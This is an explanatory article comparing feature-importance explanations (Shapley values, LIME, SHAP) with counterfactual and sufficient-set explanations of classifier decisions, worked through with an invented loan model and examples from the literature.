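# Counterfactual and feature-importance explanations of a classifier's decision: how long each is and what each tells the user

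## What does each kind of explanation say about a decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse. Its separate inputs about a case are called features, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word in a document. Most classifiers turn the features into one number, the score, and then compare it with a cut-off, the threshold, to reach a decision. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold in a given case.

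In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) distinguish estimating an applicant's probability of default from deciding whether to grant credit, because a lender may still accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough.

A model is rarely a usable explanation of what it does. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights. A student given a list of those weights would learn nothing useful about her own result. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to explain one decision at a time, using only the features.

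The two main kinds of explanation are feature importance, also called feature attribution, and counterfactuals. A feature-importance explanation lists features and gives a number for how much each contributed to the score in this case. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally a small one, that would have changed the decision. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers have largely studied the two separately.

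*A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) gives both kinds of explanation for one decision. A model predicts users' gender from the films they have watched, and it classifies one user, Sam, as male. The importance explanation ranks Sam's films and gives a weight for each. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would no longer classify Sam as male if *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible* were all removed from his viewing history.

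### A loan model with eight features

An invented example allows an exact comparison. A lender's model adds up eight features into a score, and the lender refuses any application that scores above 0. A reference applicant, who has an ordinary value on every feature, scores -1.0 and gets the loan. When an explanation method "removes" what the model knows about a feature, it replaces that feature's value with the reference applicant's. Common choices for reference values are the population mean and zero, and the choice affects the explanation.

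The applicant differs from the reference applicant on all eight features. The table shows how much each difference changes her score, along with the running total.

| Feature | Effect on the score | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| (reference applicant) | | -1.0 |
| Loan amount | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Low income | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Short credit history | +0.7 | 2.9 |
| Card utilisation | +0.5 | 3.4 |
| Debt ratio | +0.25 | 3.65 |
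| Recent enquiries | +0.2 | 3.85 |
| Years in job | -0.4 | 3.45 |
| Savings | -0.45 | 3.0 |

She scores 3.0, so the lender refuses her by a margin of 3.0. Six features count against her. Her years in the job and her savings count in her favour, but not enough to change the decision.

The model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. To put units on two of the rows, suppose she asks for £20,000, the reference applicant asks for £10,000, and the weight on loan amount is 0.2 per £1,000. The extra £10,000 then adds 2.0. Suppose also that she earns £28,000, the reference applicant earns £38,000, and the weight on income is -0.12 per £1,000. Her income is £10,000 lower and the weight is negative, so the difference adds 1.2.

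### Importance: sharing out the score

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Setting one feature to its reference value and measuring how far the score moves answers this question for the loan model, but not for models whose features interact. Sarpong and Commey show the difficulty with a very small model whose score is the product of two features, $x_1x_2$, both equal to 1 in the case at hand and 0 in the reference. Removing either feature takes the score from 1 to 0, so each appears responsible for all of it, and the two contributions add up to twice the score. If the features are instead added one at a time, starting from the reference, the first adds nothing and the second is credited with the whole score, whichever order is used.

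The Shapley value settles this by averaging over the orders. In the product model each feature adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each receives ½. Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In the use made of it here, the players are the features and the payoff is the score. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the features in a set $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

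$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score when feature $i$ is added to a set $S$ of other features. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of all the features, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in score from adding feature $i$, taken over all orders.

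Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that meets the following four conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. Two features with the same effect in every combination must get the same contribution. A feature that never changes the score must get a contribution of zero. When two models are added together, each feature's contribution in the combined model must equal the sum of its contributions in the two models.

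In a linear model the averaging turns out to be unnecessary. Write the score as $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, with weights $w_j$, and let $r_j$ stand for the reference values. Then

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_jr_j .$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, only one term changes, from $w_ir_i$ to $w_ix_i$. The square bracket is $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ whatever $S$ contains. Since the probabilities in front of the bracket sum to 1,

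$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-r_i).$$

Each feature's Shapley value here is its weight times (value minus reference), which is how the loan amount's +2.0 was calculated. The eight numbers in the table are therefore the applicant's Shapley values, and together they form her feature-importance explanation. They sum to 4.0, the difference between the reference applicant's score of -1.0 and her score of 3.0.

For models that are not linear, exact calculation can take too long because the formula needs the score for every subset of the features. A computer can easily handle the 256 subsets of eight features, but the count doubles with each further feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, classifies the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no one knows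 a method that stays fast as the number of features grows. Practical methods therefore estimate the result instead of calculating it exactly.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near the case with a simpler one. LIME makes a few thousand altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of features switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients are the importance numbers. LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the real model $f$ on the copies, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used the penalty to cap the number of features at $K$.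 With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. They conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. The loan model does not have this problem. If switching off a feature means inserting its reference value and $K$ is at least eight, a plain linear fit returns the eight numbers of the table exactly.

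SHAP estimates Shapley values proper. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME's answer and Shapley's both take the form of a base score plus one number for each feature that is present. LIME chooses its weighting by rule of thumb, and for that reason its numbers need not be Shapley values and need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes them so. Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, also switches features on and off, scores the altered cases and fits a weighted regression, but a case with $s$ of the $d$ features switched on gets the weight

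$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)} .$$

For eight features, the weight is 0.125 when one or seven are on and 0.00625 when four are. Cases with nearly all features off or nearly all on count most because they show most directly what a feature does alone and what the score loses without it. The weight is infinite when all features are off or all are on, which in practice forces the fit to pass through the reference score and the applicant's own score. The regression would give the exact Shapley values if the program could run every combination, but it runs a sample instead. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP computes the exact values in reasonable time without sampling.

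Neither method was the first to explain predictions in this way. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) traces Shapley values in supervised learning to Lipovetsky and Conklin, who used them in 2001 to explain a model's errors. It dates their use on predictions to Štrumbelj and co-workers in 2009. Štrumbelj and Kononenko soon added a sampling method that avoids evaluating every subset. Lundberg and Lee built on this work, first in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and then in the SHAP paper.

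### Counterfactuals: the nearest input with another outcome

Wachter and colleagues give the most familiar example of a counterfactual explanation. A lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that with £45,000 she would have had the loan. They took the idea from philosophy, where the truth of an "if it had been otherwise" statement depends on the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds. Translated to a classifier, the closest world is the input nearest to the actual one for which the model gives the other outcome. To find it they hold the model fixed and search over inputs $x'$:

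$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $y'$ is the target score, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two inputs. The squared term penalises an $x'$ whose score misses the target, while the distance term penalises one that is far from $x$. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and solves again until the new score is close enough to $y'$. Several runs from random starting points may produce different values of $x'$, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering these to the user as alternative explanations.

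The distance they recommend as a first choice is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature $k$ typically varies from person to person. A change of £5,000 counts for little in a feature that varies by tens of thousands. The formula also tends to concentrate the change in few features.

Suppose only the loan amount and income can change, and the applicant's other six features stay fixed. Her score has to fall by 3.0. She could achieve this either by cutting the loan by £15,000, to £5,000, or by raising her income by £25,000, to £53,000. If the median absolute deviation is £5,000 for both features, the smaller loan is at distance 3 and the higher income is at distance 5. Combinations of the two changes have distances in between. The nearest counterfactual is therefore a request for £5,000, which is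 well below what the reference applicant asks for.

A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. It tells the applicant how the lender's program would have scored a different form, not whether a smaller loan would make her a safer borrower. Wachter and colleagues don't claim that it identifies causes in the world. They also recognise that the search for a counterfactual can produce unrealistic inputs. Computer vision researchers use nearly the same technique to fool image classifiers with changes too small for a person to see, and the altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones. The new input must therefore be one that could occur, as well as being close to the original.

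### Counterfactuals: an irreducible set of features

An older definition looks for a set of features instead of searching over values. David Martens and Foster Provost proposed it for text in a 2011 working paper, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, and then in a 2014 journal article, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. Their practical example was advertising. Firms don't want their ads on pages with adult content, so a classifier screens the pages, and somebody has to tell a publisher why it blocked a particular one. Importance scores already existed, but such a classifier may use tens of thousands of words, and a list of thousands of scores is hard to read. Martens and Provost added that even the highest-scoring words don't show which combination led to the classification.

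A counterfactual explanation of a text classifier's decision is a set of words whose removal changes the class, where removing only some of them would not. For one page blocked as adult content, the set had six words, including "welcome" and "enter". Even these innocent-looking words can point to an adult site, because such sites often open with a welcome message that asks visitors to confirm their age.

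Fernández-Loría and colleagues carried the definition over to features of any type. Martens and Provost removed a word by setting its value to zero, which makes no sense for an income, so the later version substitutes a reference value suited to the application. Let $C$ be the system that makes the decisions, $I$ the case and $c$ the decision it received, and let $I'(E)$ be the same case after every feature in a set $E$ has taken its reference value. The set $E$ is a counterfactual explanation if and only if

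$$C(I'(E))\neq c,$$

$$C(I'(E'))=c\quad\text{for every } E'\subset E .$$

The upper condition requires that replacing the whole set flips the decision. The lower one requires that replacing only part of the set does not flip it, which makes the set irreducible: every feature in it is needed for the flip.

For the refused applicant, the set {loan amount, income} meets both conditions. Replacing both features with their reference values lowers her score by 3.2, from 3.0 to -0.2, and the lender grants the loan. Her score is 1.0 if only the loan amount is replaced and 1.8 if only the income is replaced, so the lender still refuses her in either case. A case can have several such sets. Replacing her loan amount, credit history and card utilisation together also lowers her score by 3.2, and replacing any two of those three is not enough to change the decision.

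The two definitions can thus disagree about the same person. Under the nearest-input definition, a smaller loan was enough by itself, since the search could lower the amount to £5,000. Under the irreducible-set definition, the loan amount can change only to its reference value of £10,000, which leaves her one point above the threshold, so her income has to change too. The nearest-input explanation gives target figures, while the irreducible-set explanation identifies the facts in her application without which she would not have been refused.

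Wachter and colleagues considered Martens and Provost's work the closest to their own in machine learning, but thought its procedure was specific to documents and hard to extend to continuous quantities such as income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who include Provost, call this a misreading that the original presentation made easy. The published procedure only removed words, but the definition of an explanation requires only some way to remove a feature's information. For a loan application, this can be done by replacing the feature's value with a reference value.

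### What moved the score, and what would have changed the outcome

In the loan model, the applicant's eight importance numbers account for the 4.0 points between the reference score and her own, and their calculation doesn't use the threshold. Her counterfactuals concern the 3.0 points between her score and the threshold. If the lender became more lenient and refused only scores above 1.5, she would still be refused and her importance numbers would stay the same. But her counterfactual explanation would change. Replacing the loan amount alone would now lower her score to 1.0 and get her the loan, so {loan amount, income} would no longer be irreducible.

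A refused applicant cannot learn from an importance explanation which changes would have reversed the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features in her refusal. She cannot tell whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether she would have had to change both, or whether even changing both would have been insufficient.

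*FLEX* (2025), a proposal for deriving importance scores from counterfactuals, points out that counterfactuals do not indicate which features matter most. The sets {loan amount, income} and {loan amount, credit history, card utilisation} both flip the decision and are both irreducible, but neither shows that her low income added 1.2 to the score and her short credit history only 0.7.

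## When does each explanation name fewer features?

The refused applicant's importance explanation has eight entries, while her shortest counterfactual, {loan amount, income}, has two features. For a linear model, the complete importance list is always at least as long as any irreducible set, because every feature in such a set pushes towards the decision and so has a non-zero entry in the list. An importance explanation can be shorter only if whoever presents it leaves entries out.

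### Why a complete importance list is long

Shapley values must add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. Counterfactuals have no such constraint (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*).

The list is long because of the averaging. The adding-up rule alone could be met by giving a single feature all of the applicant's 4.0 points. With averaging, a feature gets zero only if adding it never changes the score or if its effects in different orders cancel. In the loan model, that happens only if the feature's weight is zero or the applicant has exactly the reference value. Few people earn exactly the average income, so when the reference values are averages, nearly every feature the model uses gets a nonzero number.

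Feature-importance lists are shorter for text and browsing data, where the usual reference value is zero and most features are already zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model to identify Facebook users over 50 from 10,822 pages that users could "Like". One user had Liked 64 of these pages, so at most 64 importance numbers could differ from zero. That is still a lot to read for a user who only wants to know why he saw an advertisement, and the researchers suppose that the firm would show him the top three.

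The firm chose the number three without deriving it from the model or the case, and LIME's cap $K$ is set the same way. Ramon and colleagues add that SHAP fits its regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which tends to set small ones to exactly zero. Neither the cap nor the penalty depends on the threshold.

Shortening a feature-importance list can also mislead the user. The applicant's top three features are loan amount, income and credit history, which together add 3.9 to her score. The list looks nearly complete because the total difference is 4.0. But the five missing features add up to only 0.1 because three of them add 0.95 and the other two subtract 0.85. The top-three list therefore leaves out the two features that count in her favour. It also includes her credit history, which did not have to change for her to get the loan.

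For a linear text classifier, a list of a document's highest-weighted words is a counterfactual explanation if it stops at the smallest number of top words whose removal changes the class. Martens and Provost wrote that this length is more suitable than showing the top ten words.

### Removing the largest contributions first

For a linear model, a simple rule finds a shortest counterfactual. Take the features that push towards the decision, sort them by contribution, and replace them with their reference values from the largest down until the decision flips. With contributions $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots$ and a margin of $m$, the number of features replaced is

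$$k^*=\min\{k:\;a_1+a_2+\dots+a_k\ge m\}.$$

For the refused applicant, the rule stops after loan amount and income.

This rule is greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking item at each step without looking ahead. It finds the best answer, which greedy rules often miss, because each feature in a linear model lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else has changed. The set of $k$ features with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score the most of any set that size. If it falls short of the margin, every other set of $k$ features does too, so no set smaller than $k^*$ can flip the decision. The chosen set is also irreducible, because removing any feature leaves only $k^*-1$, too few to reach the margin.

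Martens and Provost proved the result for models that record only whether a word is present, then extended it to word counts and weighted frequencies. The result also holds if the model passes its linear score through an increasing function, such as the logistic function, which turns the score into a probability.

The rule gives one shortest set, but a case may have other irreducible sets. Martens and Provost's search program, SEDC, looks for these as well. It tries each feature alone, then repeatedly takes the unsuccessful combination that has brought the score closest to flipping and tries adding each remaining feature to it. It skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. On the loan model it would proceed as follows:

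1. No single feature flips the decision. The loan amount comes closest, leaving a score of 1.0. Adding income brings the score to -0.2, so {loan amount, income} is an explanation.
2. The best unsuccessful combination is now {loan amount, credit history}, at 0.3. Adding card utilisation brings the score to -0.2, which gives an explanation with three features.
3. The best unsuccessful combination is now {loan amount, credit history, debt ratio}, at 0.05. Adding recent enquiries brings the score to -0.15, which gives an explanation with four.

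The applicant has no other irreducible sets. Her other five unfavourable features lower the score by only 2.85 in total, so every set must include the loan amount, and the other features in the set must together contribute at least 1.0 more.

Albini and colleagues call irreducible counterfactuals "maximally sparse". The name can mislead, because the applicant's four-feature set qualifies just as her two-feature set does.

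The applicant's importance list gives the eight contributions but not her margin. If she also knew her margin, she could work out all three sets with pencil and paper. Ramon and colleagues built two methods, LIME-C and SHAP-C, on this connection between the two kinds of explanation. Each first computes an importance ranking with no cap on the number of features, then removes features from the top until the class changes.

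### When the model is not linear

The proof fails if a feature's effect depends on the other features. Suppose a case has a margin of 3.0 and two of its features duplicate each other. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other carries the same information, but removing both lowers the score by 4.0. Three further features lower the score by 1.1 each. The greedy rule removes these three and stops, although the shortest set is the two duplicates.

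Ranking the features by Shapley value would find the pair. Averaged over all orders, the duplicates split their 4.0 points equally, and each one's 2.0 is higher than the 1.1 for each of the other features. This is one reason to expect an importance ranking to be a useful starting point for a counterfactual search. It carries no guarantee either, since the features with the highest averages may not be the combination that flips the decision.

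Finding a shortest set can be very hard, depending on the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) examines the problem of finding the fewest yes/no features whose flipping changes the classification. For a perceptron, a linear model with a threshold, this takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the number of features. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, and, as with exact Shapley values, nobody knows a fast method.

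Even a nearly shortest answer is hard to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) shows that, under the nearest-input definition of Wachter and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Here $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial. The result applies even to simple neural networks, sums of decision trees and models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours.

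These are worst cases, and results may be better in practice. After running SEDC, Martens and Provost tried to shorten its explanations by swapping several words for a smaller number of others. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, each by one word, and took up to two hours per explanation. But they tried at most 5,000 combinations each time, so they could have missed shorter sets. A long counterfactual for a non-linear model may therefore be due to a poor search, a lot of evidence for the decision, or both.

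### The margin

The larger the applicant's margin, the more features her shortest counterfactual needs.

| Lender refuses scores above | Her margin | Entries in the importance list | Features in the shortest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 8 | 2 |
| -0.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 3 |
| -0.95 | 3.95 | 8 | 4 |

With the threshold at 2.4, she has five irreducible sets: {loan amount}, {income}, {credit history}, {card utilisation, debt ratio} and {card utilisation, recent enquiries}. Each of the three largest contributions covers the margin of 0.6 alone. Card utilisation contributes only 0.5, so it covers the margin only when combined with one of the two smaller features.

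A stricter lender makes the counterfactuals longer, but they never need more than four features. The reference applicant scores -1.0 and must still get the loan, so the margin cannot exceed 4.0, and the four largest contributions add up to 4.4.

A narrow margin also explains the short counterfactuals of the Facebook user with 64 Likes. The model put the probability that he was over 50 at 42%, and the firm targeted everybody above 41.1%. The probability had to fall by less than one percentage point, so removing almost any strong piece of evidence was enough to change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list five counterfactual explanations for him, each with a single page. For instance, the firm would not have targeted him if he had not Liked Paul McCartney, or if he had not Liked Elvis Presley.

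### Concentrated, scattered and redundant evidence

Counterfactuals are long when many small contributions produce the decision. Suppose a different lender's model has 100 features, each adding 0.05 to an applicant's score, and the reference score is -1.02. The applicant scores 3.98. Replacing 79 features lowers her score to 0.03, which is still a refusal, so 80 must be replaced for her to get the loan. Any 80 will do, so she has more than $5\times10^{20}$ counterfactual explanations, all the same length and none better than another.

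Neither kind of explanation works well here in its usual form. A top-three importance list is short but covers only 3% of the difference between her score and the reference score. The complete list has 100 entries, though it can be replaced with one sentence stating that every feature counted equally against her.

In practice, a decision further above the threshold can have a shorter explanation if its weight is concentrated in fewer features. Martens and Provost give an example, though they don't comment on it, in two web pages that their linear classifier labelled as adult content. One page scored 0.229 above the threshold, and its explanation had seven words. The other scored 0.895 above it, but removing four words was enough to change the label. Those four words carried about seven times as much weight, on average, as the seven words in the first explanation.

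They also describe two kinds of page for which a search with a limit on length finds no explanation. Some pages have very many words that each provide weak evidence, as in the 100-feature example. Others have many words that each provide strong evidence, so the score stays above the threshold even after a dozen are removed. In both cases, they suggest showing the user the best partial explanation found so far.

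Redundancy means that the case contains more evidence than the decision required. For example, one rule might flag a card payment only if all ten warning signs are present, while another flags it if any of them is present. Both rules flag a payment with all ten signs. Under the "all" rule, removing any one sign clears the payment, so there are ten counterfactuals of one feature each. Under the "any" rule, clearing the payment requires removing all ten signs, so the only counterfactual contains all ten. The Shapley values are the same under both rules, 0.1 for each sign, because the ten signs play identical roles.

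Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same effect in loan data from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. Their simulated lender refused applicants with a predicted probability of default above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and the income change, and replacing either with its average was enough to get the loan. When they made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold 2.5 percentage points, both had to change, so the two one-feature counterfactuals were replaced by one with two features. Although they had computed the SHAP values for the decision itself instead of the score, the values stayed at 0.5 for both features.

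Developers can influence how concentrated the evidence is. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures each decision by the smallest number of features that must return to their reference values to flip it. That number is two for the refused applicant. For each training case with the decision of interest, the paper's training method finds the single replacement that lowers the score most, and penalises the model if the score is still above the threshold. A model trained this way tends to make decisions that replacing one feature can reverse, even if it uses many features overall.

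### How the distance measure changes the count

A nearest-input search chooses how far each feature moves, and the number of features it changes depends on how it measures distance.

Take a linear model with two features, weights of 3 and 4, and a margin of 5. The search looks for reductions $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ with $3\delta_1+4\delta_2=5$. Ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2}$, is smallest when the changes are proportional to the weights:

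$$(\delta_1,\delta_2)=\frac{5}{3^2+4^2}\,(3,4)=(0.6,\;0.8).$$

Both features change, and the distance is 1. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, this solution has a distance of 1.4. Changing only the second feature gives a shorter distance of 5/4 = 1.25.

The difference arises because straight-line distance squares each change, so a small change to a feature adds almost nothing. The nearest input therefore changes every feature with a non-zero weight at least a little, and with 100 such features it would change all 100. Under the sum of absolute changes, every unit of change adds the same amount, so the nearest input changes only the feature with the most effect per unit.

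Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance as a scaled sum of absolute changes, which is why the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual changed only her loan amount. With straight-line distance and the same scaling, the nearest counterfactual would change both her loan amount, to about £8,970, and her income, from £28,000 to about £34,620.

Even minimizing the sum of absolute changes can mean changing several features if each can move only so far. If the applicant needs to borrow at least £12,000, cutting the loan to that amount removes 1.6 points of her margin. Her income would have to rise to about £39,700 to remove the other 1.4. The search changes the most effective feature as far as it can and then moves to the next, much as the greedy rule does.

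Sun and colleagues observe that most research on counterfactuals minimises one of these distances or a similar cost, and that the shortest path to the decision boundary generally changes many features, so they count features directly. But Albini and colleagues note that counterfactuals that change few features may be less plausible as real inputs, because features that normally vary together no longer do. A search restricted to realistic inputs may change extra features that have no effect on the decision.

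### Decisions made for want of evidence

Some decisions have no counterfactual that works by removing evidence. Suppose a second applicant matches the reference applicant except for her years in the job and her savings, which take 0.4 and 0.45 off her score. She scores -1.85 and gets the loan. Replacing either or both features with the reference applicant's values raises her score to at most -1.0, so she still gets the loan. She therefore has no counterfactual of this kind, although her importance explanation lists two features.

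The lender in this model grants a loan unless something counts against the applicant, so granting is the default decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues set default decisions aside because explaining one usually amounts to saying that there was not enough evidence for any other decision. Sun and colleagues face a related problem when the reference case itself gets the decision they want to explain, since moving a case towards the reference may then not change the decision. Their training procedure includes an extra penalty to keep the reference on the other side of the threshold.

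A default decision can still have an evidence-removing counterfactual if the case contains strong evidence on both sides. For example, a payment from abroad may look suspicious but pass because the cardholder recently reported a trip. Without the report, the bank would have flagged it. Martens and Provost found explanations of this kind for all 46 pages that their classifier had wrongly passed as harmless. The classifier reclassified one page as adult content when they removed "watch" and "bikini", which had outweighed the evidence for adult content. For pages that really are harmless, they expected such explanations to be nearly meaningless, since the user would learn only that the page would count as adult content if only its few suspicious words were left.

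The nearest-input definition avoids part of the difficulty because it can add evidence as well as remove it. The second applicant would have been refused if she had asked for slightly more than £19,250 instead of £10,000. For text, adding evidence opens up too many possibilities to be of much use. Martens and Provost wrote that a page often passes because it has none of the countless word combinations that would have made the model block it. They thought that people who ask why a page passed usually believe the model has made a mistake, and that they need a way to correct it.

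## Does the explanation name what was necessary or what was enough?

An applicant who asks why she was refused a loan may want to know what would have had to be different for her to get it, which a counterfactual addresses, or how much each fact contributed, which an importance explanation addresses. She may instead want to know which facts were enough for the refusal, whatever else was on her form.

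*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* describes a hypothetical journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor could give a rejected author a counterfactual explanation, that the program would have accepted the paper if it had a better motivation and two fewer formulas. Or the editor could say that the paper has more than ten pages and type smaller than 11 point, and that the program rejects every such paper regardless of its content.

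The page count and the type size together form a sufficient set. Such a set consists of feature values from the case that together guarantee the same decision, whatever allowed values the other features take. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

### Different rules with the same importance scores

The ten warning signs had the same Shapley values under the "any" and "all" rules for flagging a card payment, although the counterfactuals differed in length. The rule with the longer counterfactual has the smaller sufficient set. The table extends the comparison to lenders who check for $n$ signs and refuse anyone with at least $s$ of them, using an applicant who has all $n$.

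| Lender refuses anyone with | Signs she must lose to get the loan | Signs that are sufficient for refusal | Shapley value of each sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one sign | $n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| at least $s$ signs | $n-s+1$ | $s$ | $1/n$ |
| all $n$ signs | 1 | $n$ | $1/n$ |

The Shapley values here are calculated for the decision, with a refusal counted as 1 and a loan as 0. They give the applicant no information about which rule the lender uses.

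The two lengths in each row add up to $n+1$, so a rule that makes one explanation shorter makes the other longer. For the applicant with 100 equal features, any 21 features are sufficient for the refusal, since they raise the reference score from -1.02 to 0.03, but 80 must change for her to get the loan.

### Working out one list from the other

Suppose each feature in the eight-feature loan model can take either the applicant's value or the reference value. Her loan amount alone is then a sufficient set for refusal. The combination most favourable to her keeps her years in the job and her savings, and sets the other five features that count against her to their reference values. She still scores $-1.0+2.0-0.85=0.15$, and the lender refuses her. The same calculation gives three more minimal sufficient sets.

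| Irreducible counterfactuals | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| {loan amount, income} | {loan amount} |
| {loan amount, credit history, card utilisation} | {income, credit history} |
| {loan amount, credit history, debt ratio, recent enquiries} | {income, card utilisation, debt ratio} |
| | {income, card utilisation, recent enquiries} |

Every set on the left shares at least one feature with every set on the right. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that this always happens, and that either list determines the other. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of all irreducible counterfactual sets for a case. Then a set $S$ is sufficient if and only if

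$$S\cap C\neq\emptyset\quad\text{for every } C\in\mathcal{C},$$

and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets with this property. The result also holds with the two kinds of set exchanged. Mathematicians call $S$ a hitting set of $\mathcal{C}$, and the relationship is known as a duality. Ignatiev and colleagues derived it from work by Raymond Reiter in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every counterfactual set. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some counterfactual set, one could flip the decision by changing the counterfactual set while holding the sufficient set fixed, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, suppose $S$ shares a feature with every counterfactual set. Any change that flipped the decision while leaving $S$ fixed would contain an irreducible counterfactual set with no feature in $S$, which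 contradicts the assumption, so $S$ is sufficient.

A feature can therefore flip the decision alone exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. The applicant has no such feature. Conversely, the loan amount appears in all her counterfactuals because it is sufficient alone. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in at least one counterfactual if and only if it appears in at least one sufficient set. Her years in the job and her savings appear in neither list, although their importance numbers, -0.4 and -0.45, are larger in magnitude than those of her debt ratio and recent enquiries.

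Both lists depend on which values the features may take. If the loan amount could fall as low as £5,000, changing it alone could flip the decision, and that change would be her only irreducible counterfactual. Her income and credit history would then no longer be sufficient for the original decision, because a small enough loan would outweigh them.

The duality also requires the counterfactuals to cover every change of decision, not just changes to one chosen alternative. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the example of a program that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. The freezing temperature is enough to rule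 out the beach, which requires a hot day, but it isn't enough to guarantee the cinema, because a friend who likes skiing would go to the mountain.

In theory, either sufficient sets or counterfactual sets can be longer. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every set of both kinds for models trained on six datasets, including ones about loans, incomes and reoffending. Sufficient sets averaged 1.9 to 7.5 features, depending on the dataset, while counterfactual sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6. The counterfactual sets were shorter on all six datasets, but there were also more of them.

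### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues connect the two kinds of explanation using computer scientist Joseph Halpern's account of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. A feature's value is a "but-for" cause of the output if changing it alone changes the output. Under the more permissive definition they use, it is an actual cause if changing it would change the output after some other features had been set to different values.

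Their example is a model with three yes/no features that outputs 1 when $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\ge0.5$. Suppose all three features equal 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output, so $x_1$ is a but-for cause. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.5, so the output stays at 1. But if $x_3$ were already 0, setting $x_2$ to 0 would change the output, so $x_2$ is an actual cause but not a but-for cause.

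Few features in real models are always necessary or always sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues turn both ideas into probabilities. For a feature $x_j$ with value $a$ and a model output $y^*$, and with necessity read in the but-for sense, the two measures are

$$\alpha=\Pr(\text{changing } x_j \text{ changes the output}\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*),$$

$$\beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j \text{ is set to } a).$$

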